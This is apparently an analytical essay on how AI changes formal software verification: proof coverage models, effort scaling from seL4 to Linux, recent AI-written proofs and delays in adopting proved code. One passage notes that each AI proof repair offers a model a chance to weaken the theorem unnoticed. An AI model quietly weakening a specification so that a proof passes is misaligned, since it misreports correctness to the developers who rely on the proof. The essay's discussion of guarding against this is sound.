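| Code changed each year | 50,000 lines proved a year | 100,000 | 200,000 |
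|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 13% | 25% | 50% |

Coverage halves if AI doubles the pace of code changes but not the pace of proof, and stays the same if AI doubles both. AI therefore raises coverage only if it speeds up proof more than it speeds up code changes. Coverage also rises slowly. If developers start with nothing proved and prove 100,000 lines a year of a million-line program that changes by 20% a year, they will have covered only 34% after five years, and coverage will level off at 50%.

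The model leaves out one effect that adds work and one that reduces it. Changing one line can break proofs about many others, as the seL4 team found with its 150 invariants. But repairing a proof usually takes less work than writing one, because most of the old argument still holds. If each changed line also breaks the proofs of two others, and a repair takes a quarter as much work as a new proof, the yearly work is three quarters of what the table assumes. Developers can also choose what to prove. If 100,000 of the million lines are a core that changes by 2% a year, keeping the core fully proved means re-proving 2,000 lines a year.

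Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reach a related result about protecting AI systems from malicious inputs. They assume that there are N possible attacks and that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. If repairs work and later updates never undo them, the defender blocks every attack within N ÷ ε rounds on average. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender still blocks each one eventually, but may never have all of them blocked at once. Software that keeps growing is in much the same position. Proofs help keep updates from undoing earlier protection, because developers who rerun them on every change find out immediately when an update has done so.

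### Why proofs break

Suppose the chat program's developers lengthen the time stamp from 8 bytes to 12, so that the longest message that fits is now 52 bytes. If they forget to change the limit of 56 in the check, the proof fails because n + 12 is more than 64 for lengths 53 to 56, and the failure reveals a real bug. If they do change the limit to 52, the old proof still fails, because it derived n + 8 ≤ 64 from n ≤ 56. Any other proof that relied on the function accepting 56-byte messages also fails, even though the code it covers hasn't changed.

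Proofs can also break when the code stays the same, as Ochem's old proof about copying buffers did when a new version of the prover searched differently. He gave it to an AI agent, which needed a few hints and about an hour, mostly spent running the prover, to get the proof to pass with time limits of 120 seconds instead of 600. The code already contained notes the prover could use to check that it was correct, and the prover's output showed exactly which checks failed. This was the easiest kind of repair because the code had not changed and Ochem already knew it was correct. When the code has changed, the agent also has to work out whether the proof failed because the code is now wrong.

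*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a harder repair, in which AI models extended a proof about a compiler to cover a more complex source language, "but not without frustration and limitations." Every repair also gives a model another chance to weaken the theorem unnoticed. Keeping the specification in a trusted file prevents that, but some changes, such as the longer time stamp, require a new specification, which a person has to approve. A project with thousands of AI changes a month would need many such approvals, unless its specifications cover only properties that rarely change, such as that the program never crashes.

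### Writing the proof with the code

The model assumes that new code arrives unproved. If AI writes each new piece together with its proof, and keeps the proofs up to date, rapid change helps the defender, because every year more of the old code gives way to proved code. In a program that starts with no proofs and changes by 20% a year, the unproved share after t years is

    0.8^t

which is 51% after three years and 11% after ten. At 40% a year it would be 22% after three. If only some of the new code comes with a proof, coverage moves towards that share instead of towards 100%.

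The AI can also design new code with the proof in mind, writing each loop's invariant along with the loop. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* proposes that AI write programs this way in languages designed for proofs, and that a verified compiler translate them, so users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

Current practice is a long way from that. In one of the essay's examples, Microsoft researchers used AI to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. That is impressive, but textbook algorithms, like vericoding tasks, come with statements of what they should do. Bun better shows what developers choose when nothing prevents them from using proof. Its team had Anthropic's strongest models and wanted to eliminate memory errors, but it relied on tests, AI reviewers, fuzzing and the Rust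 compiler.

One reason is that Bun is meant to replace an older program, Node.js, and aims to do whatever Node.js does. The nearest thing to a specification of Node.js is its own test suite, and Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more of those tests than version 1.3 did. Turning thousands of tests into general statements would be a large project. The share of new code with a full proof is therefore probably close to zero across the industry. The share with a compiler's guarantee of memory safety is much larger and can grow without anybody writing a specification, so porting old C and C++ code to Rust is one of the quicker ways to reduce exposure.

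### Programs that nobody else uses

Schneier describes a future of "instant software", in which people have an AI write a program for one task and delete it afterwards. An attacker usually can't get the code of such a program, would gain only one victim by breaking it, and may find that it no longer exists. Schneier thinks the variety of these programs favours defenders. He expects attackers to concentrate on open-source code, which they can read, and on old software in cars, cameras and factories, which often has nobody to update it. He also points out that much instant software will stay on networks for a long time, and that some will end up in shared libraries where attackers can study it.

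As attacks get cheaper, being unique protects a program less, just as being small protects a firm less. If finding a flaw costs $1,000 and each victim is worth $50, a program with 10,000 vulnerable users is worth attacking and a program with one user is not. If finding a flaw costs only $25, the amount Searchlight Cyber spent on WordPress, the single user is worth attacking too, provided the attacker can reach the program. Custom programs may also be less varied than they look. An attacker could ask the AI model that wrote a program for others of the same kind and look for mistakes the model tends to repeat.

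Proving a program correct is rarely worthwhile if one person will use it for an afternoon, since the proof protects nobody else. But as people generate more software for themselves, it matters more that the shared software underneath is correct. Many custom JavaScript programs will run on Bun or Node.js, where one flaw could expose all of them. Bun's parsers would be a sensible place to start writing proofs, because they read files that may come from strangers. Bun already fuzzes every parser around the clock, so the harnesses that Anthropic's method turns into theorems already exist.

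## From seL4 to Linux: estimates of how long the exposed period lasts

The estimates for proving Bun, from 15 days to almost three years, assumed that a program twice as long needs twice as much proof. Measurements from the seL4 project suggest that it needs about four times as much. The difference hardly matters for a small library, but for Linux it could determine whether anyone ever finishes a proof. It also affects the length of the exposed period, when AI makes exploitation easy but most important software is still neither proved nor fixed.

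### Effort that grows with the square of size

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is an essay on Substack from late 2025 or early 2026. It mentions the espionage campaign run with Claude Code that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but none of the large AI proofs of the following autumn. Its estimate combines three findings, based on limited data. The effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length, the length grows with the square of the specification's length, and in parts of seL4 the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code. Together they give

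    E(n) = P × (n ÷ L)²

where E(n) is the number of person-years needed to prove n lines of code, and P and L are the effort and size of a finished project. The essay uses seL4, rounded to 20 person-years and 10,000 lines. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so it needs 20 × 10² = 2,000 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, and needs 20 × 4,000² = 320 million person-years.

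A plausible reason for the quadratic growth is that every part of a kernel has to preserve every invariant. With 100 functions and 50 invariants, there are 5,000 combinations to check. If the code doubles and the number of invariants doubles with it, there are 20,000.

The exact values of P and L matter much less. According to Trustworthy Systems, seL4 took about 25 person-years including design and new research, and the proof left out some of the kernel's code. The essay switches to a more optimistic 8 person-years for Linux, which still gives 128 million person-years.

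To find out which programs are feasible, the essay needs a limit on what anyone would spend. It takes 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort that had gone into writing Linux. If AI makes provers s times as productive, then

    largest feasible program = L × √(s × 7,500 ÷ P)

This gives 194,000 lines without AI, 612,000 with a 10-fold speed-up and 1.9 million with a 100-fold one. The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Program length grows with the square root of proving speed, so provers who work 100 times faster can handle a program only ten times as long.

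### Why the exponent matters more than the speed-up

If effort grew in proportion to size, the formula would be E(n) = P × n ÷ L, and Linux would take 80,000 person-years. The table gives estimates from both formulas for programs of different sizes. All the line counts except Bun's come from the essay.

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years, square of size | Person-years, proportional to size |
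|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 | 100 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 110 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 4,500 | 300 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,870 | 312 |
| Bun | 780,000 | 122,000 | 1,560 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 80,000 |

With proportional effort, a 10-fold speed-up reduces the effort for Linux to 8,000 person-years, just above the essay's limit. With quadratic effort, reaching that limit would require a speed-up of almost 43,000-fold. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 divides the effort by n ÷ L, which is 4,000 for Linux but only about 16 for SQLite. For SQLite, a 100-fold speed-up would help more than lowering the exponent.

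The two growth assumptions also give very different estimates if AI writes the proof. Scaling up seL4's 200,000 lines of proof to Linux gives 800 million lines if proof length grows in proportion to code size, and 3.2 trillion if it grows with the square of code size. At the pace and token use of the Fermat proof, a single run would take 22 months and cost about $9 million for the shorter proof, and take 7,400 years and cost about $37 billion for the longer one. Running thousands of teams of agents at once would cut the time but not the cost.

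There is little evidence for either exponent. The exponent of two comes from people verifying a kernel by hand, where almost everything interacts. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) warns that the ratio of proof to code means little unless the two grow in proportion, and notes that seL4 has by far the longest specification of the systems it compares. By that argument, the complexity of what a program has to do predicts the effort better than its number of lines. Consistent with this, SafeJIT is smaller than seL4 but needed three times as much proof per line of code.

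A large program can also escape the square if its developers can prove it in pieces. In a comment on the Linux news site LWN, DemiMarie (2025), in *Formal verification techniques*, argues that the effort is quadratic in the size of a module, not of the whole program. With modules of m lines each, the total is

    (n ÷ m) × P × (m ÷ L)² = P × n × m ÷ L²

For Linux, the estimate is 8,000 person-years with 1,000-line modules, 80,000 with 10,000-line modules (the same as the proportional estimate), and 800,000 with 100,000-line modules. DemiMarie still expects a proof of Linux to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, if not trillions, but shows no calculation. At $200,000 per person-year, that cost would correspond to modules of 100,000 lines or more.

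The formula assumes that each module can be proved without examining the others' internals. In Linux, a faulty driver can overwrite almost any of the kernel's memory, so that assumption fails unless somebody first proves that each module stays within its own data. Heiser (2009), in *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, called verification "out of the question" for any kernel that isn't a microkernel. He added that a proved kernel makes the programs above it easier to verify, because it isolates them from one another. Heiser helped design a microkernel, and he was writing about human provers. But his point about isolation still applies to AI, and suggests that redesigning a system may help verification more than improving the prover would.

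There are other ways to get this separation. Rust's compiler enforces much of it, which helped Microsoft verify SymCrypt one function at a time. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) recommends generating code and proof together as a way to reach larger systems. Both methods suit new or rewritten code much better than 40 million lines of existing C.

### How the forecast of 3- to 10-fold gains has held up

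The essay forecasts that AI will make verification 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years, unless there is a major effort to do better. The forecast draws on evidence from mathematics and software. In mathematics, the best models answered a three-hour competition paper in about 100 seconds, roughly 100 times as fast as people. In software, one study found programmers 56% faster with AI and another found them 19% slower, while Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain.

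According to the essay, verification is much closer to software than to mathematics. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for both sides in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*. They expected better mathematical reasoning to help verify safety-critical software, but found that models did much worse on realistic work than on benchmarks.

Since then, several projects have provided something to compare the forecast with:

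- The proof of the Move borrow checker went four or five times faster with AI help than its developers' estimate for working without it.
- Nine people worked on the Signal proof for four weeks, about 0.7 person-years if they did nothing else. Chaudhuri and colleagues say such work has historically taken expert teams years. If that means five experts for three years, the gain is about 20-fold.
- Theorem reports that translating and proving all 1,276 statements of a textbook took two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years, a gain of about 350-fold.

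Nobody has published a comparison for Claude's 123 libraries, but the essay's formula gives a rough one. A typical compiled file in the project had 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET. At ten instructions a line, that is about 1,800 lines of C, for which the formula gives 0.65 person-years. All 239 entry points would then take about 155 person-years. Anthropic lists 15 authors, and if they all worked on the proofs for four weeks, they spent about 1.2 person-years, so the gain would be about 130-fold.

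That number overstates the gain. The formula is for functional correctness, but these proofs establish only crash freedom. The estimate also counts the C standard library again for each entry point, although human provers would verify it once. The four weeks may not include building the tools, and the 239 excludes failed attempts. Even a tenth of the estimated gain would be 13-fold, which is above the essay's range, so the forecast was probably too low for small programs with ready-made specifications. The only project inside the range, the Move proof, was also the only one in which people and AI worked together on a single connected system.

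None of these projects shows how effort grows with program size. The autumn projects did not attempt to prove functional correctness for a 100,000-line program or to keep a proof up to date through a year of releases. Claude's proofs also left out multithreaded programs. According to the essay, AI is unlikely to help much with these, because researchers still lack good ways to state what such programs should do. Google DeepMind told reporters that extending the method to large codebases needs further work (UA.News, *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*).

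Anthropic could probably estimate the exponent from data it already has on how many tokens each of the 239 proofs used and how large each program was. If programs twice as large needed twice as many tokens, the exponent would be about 1, and if they needed four times as many, about 2. The estimate would be uncertain because the programs are all fairly small and vary in difficulty, but it would be much better than an extrapolation from one human project.

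The Fermat proof is a reason to expect an exponent below 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents kept a plain-language description of every theorem so that others could find and reuse it. A theorem stays true whatever anyone proves next, so adding one creates no extra work on the earlier ones. But when functions share memory, a new one can break an invariant that all the others rely on. AI agents can also work in parallel far more easily than people. By the essay's calculation, a 100,000-line program would take 40 people five years even with a 10-fold speed-up. An AI company could put 4,000 agents on it, and they would need less than three weeks if they could divide the work as well as the 40 people.

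### Forecasts from people with something to sell

Start-ups and their supporters give the shortest timescales. &Truth promises proofs in hours or days, and Metz mentions Axiom and Logical Intelligence as competitors. &Truth's co-founder cites recent proofs in mathematics as evidence, but they don't show how quickly people can write specifications for software. Galois, which sells verification, is more cautious, writing that AI "may" finally make it practical at scale.

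Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* forecasts widespread use "in years not decades", with risks shifting strongly in favour of defenders. Atlas promotes an approach in which AI has to produce output that people can verify, and the document sets out its strategy. Kleppmann, who was not selling verification, thought it could be fully automated within a few years. Both forecasts concern what AI will make possible, but attackers will still find unproved code for as long as people keep running it.

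In 2025, at an event meant to attract users from the defence industry, a DARPA official named McHenry declared it "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". DARPA had paid for many of the tools on display. The line was a call to action, but as a forecast it failed within months, when cheaper attacks on Firefox, WordPress and PHP appeared in 2026. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* is more cautious, reporting that the armed services have taken up many of the tools but that security will not improve dramatically without broad adoption. That judgement is based on experience with real weapons systems, a kind of evidence the start-ups lack.

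Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run after a difficult transition, but does not say when. Its evidence that the exposed period has begun is strong. When it introduced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws had "all dropped dramatically", and outsiders have since shown the same with other companies' models. In May 2026, CyberScoop reports, Anthropic described an "urgent need" for as many organisations as possible to improve their defences. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to believe that they will favour defenders in the end. That makes its warnings about the transition more convincing than its optimism about what follows.

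The doubters have less money at stake, but they haven't tested their numbers either. DemiMarie's estimate for Linux is a guess. The essay's forecast depends on one kernel and excludes the time needed to write specifications. But its conclusion that full operating systems and browsers are out of reach looks right for now, since no verification project has come close to that size.

### What AI shortens and what it does not

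A proof protects people only after someone has written a specification, finished the proof, persuaded developers to adopt the code and replaced the old copies. Speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. Suppose a web company and a factory both depend on the same 50,000-line library (the numbers here are invented).

| Step | Months for the web company | Months for the factory |
|---|---|---|
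| Writing the specification | 12 | 12 |
| Proving the code | 60 | 60 |
| Adopting the proved version | 6 | 24 |
| Replacing old equipment | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 78 | 216 |
| Total if AI proves 100 times faster | 19 | 157 |

Faster proof cuts the web company's wait by about three quarters and the factory's by little more than a quarter. If AI also wrote the specification ten times faster, the web company's wait would fall to about eight months, but the factory's would still be more than twelve years.

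AI has shortened proof more than any other part of the exposed period. Claude's team covered 123 libraries in a few weeks, and OSS-Fuzz has more than 1,000 projects. At that rate, crash-freedom proofs for the rest would take less than a year. But the remaining projects are probably harder, and the team chose to publish its successes, so two or three years seems a reasonable guess for most of them. Nobody can give a sensible date for a browser or for Linux until the exponent is known. Repairs are also getting faster, as Ochem found with his old proof.

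**Specification** has become faster where a fuzz test or published standard already exists, but elsewhere it still depends on people. When the cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalise the mathematics of a protocol, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* estimates that a full protocol can require someone to check a thousand lines of Lean. That takes a few days, but checking thousands of programs would need far more trained readers than there are. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* therefore proposes an international fellowship to train many computer scientists quickly. AI can also help with checking, which Succinct's staff found much easier after Claude built a document showing each formal statement next to its English version.

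Verified software has a poor record of **adoption**. The compiler CompCert is used in only a few safety-critical products, partly because the code it produces can run more slowly than code from compilers with unproved optimisations. Firefox's developers hesitated over HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, because its machine-generated code didn't match their style, though they did use parts of it. AI could deal with both problems by proving more optimisations and rewriting code in the house style. It could also give a new library all the functions of the one it replaces, some of which were missing from miTLS. Claude's method avoids most of these difficulties because it proves developers' existing code correct and patches it where necessary.

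The remaining obstacles are money and caution. Everyone who uses an open-source library benefits from a proof, but its maintainers bear the cost, so few have a reason to start. For now, AI companies are paying. Google DeepMind did the Signal work free of charge as research, and Anthropic chose its 123 libraries itself. This funding will last only as long as the companies want publicity or training data from such projects, and it doesn't cover the private code of a bank or hospital. Operators of power and water systems, which have to keep running, are often reluctant to install even critical security patches and would be slower still to accept new code.

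**Replacement** of old systems depends partly on software and partly on hardware. AI clearly helps with the software, as the 11-day port of Bun showed, and according to the essay, rewriting in a memory-safe language is likely to take less work than proof. DARPA's V-SPELLS programme provides tools for modernising large legacy systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*. But proving that a rewritten COBOL program still does what the old one did would first require a mathematical definition of the COBOL dialect the old one was written in.

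For hardware, the delay depends mostly on how long the equipment stays in use. A controller that a factory installs in 2026 and keeps for 15 years will run until 2041. If its maker never sends an update, software proved correct next month won't reach it, and the owner can only disconnect it from the network or replace it.
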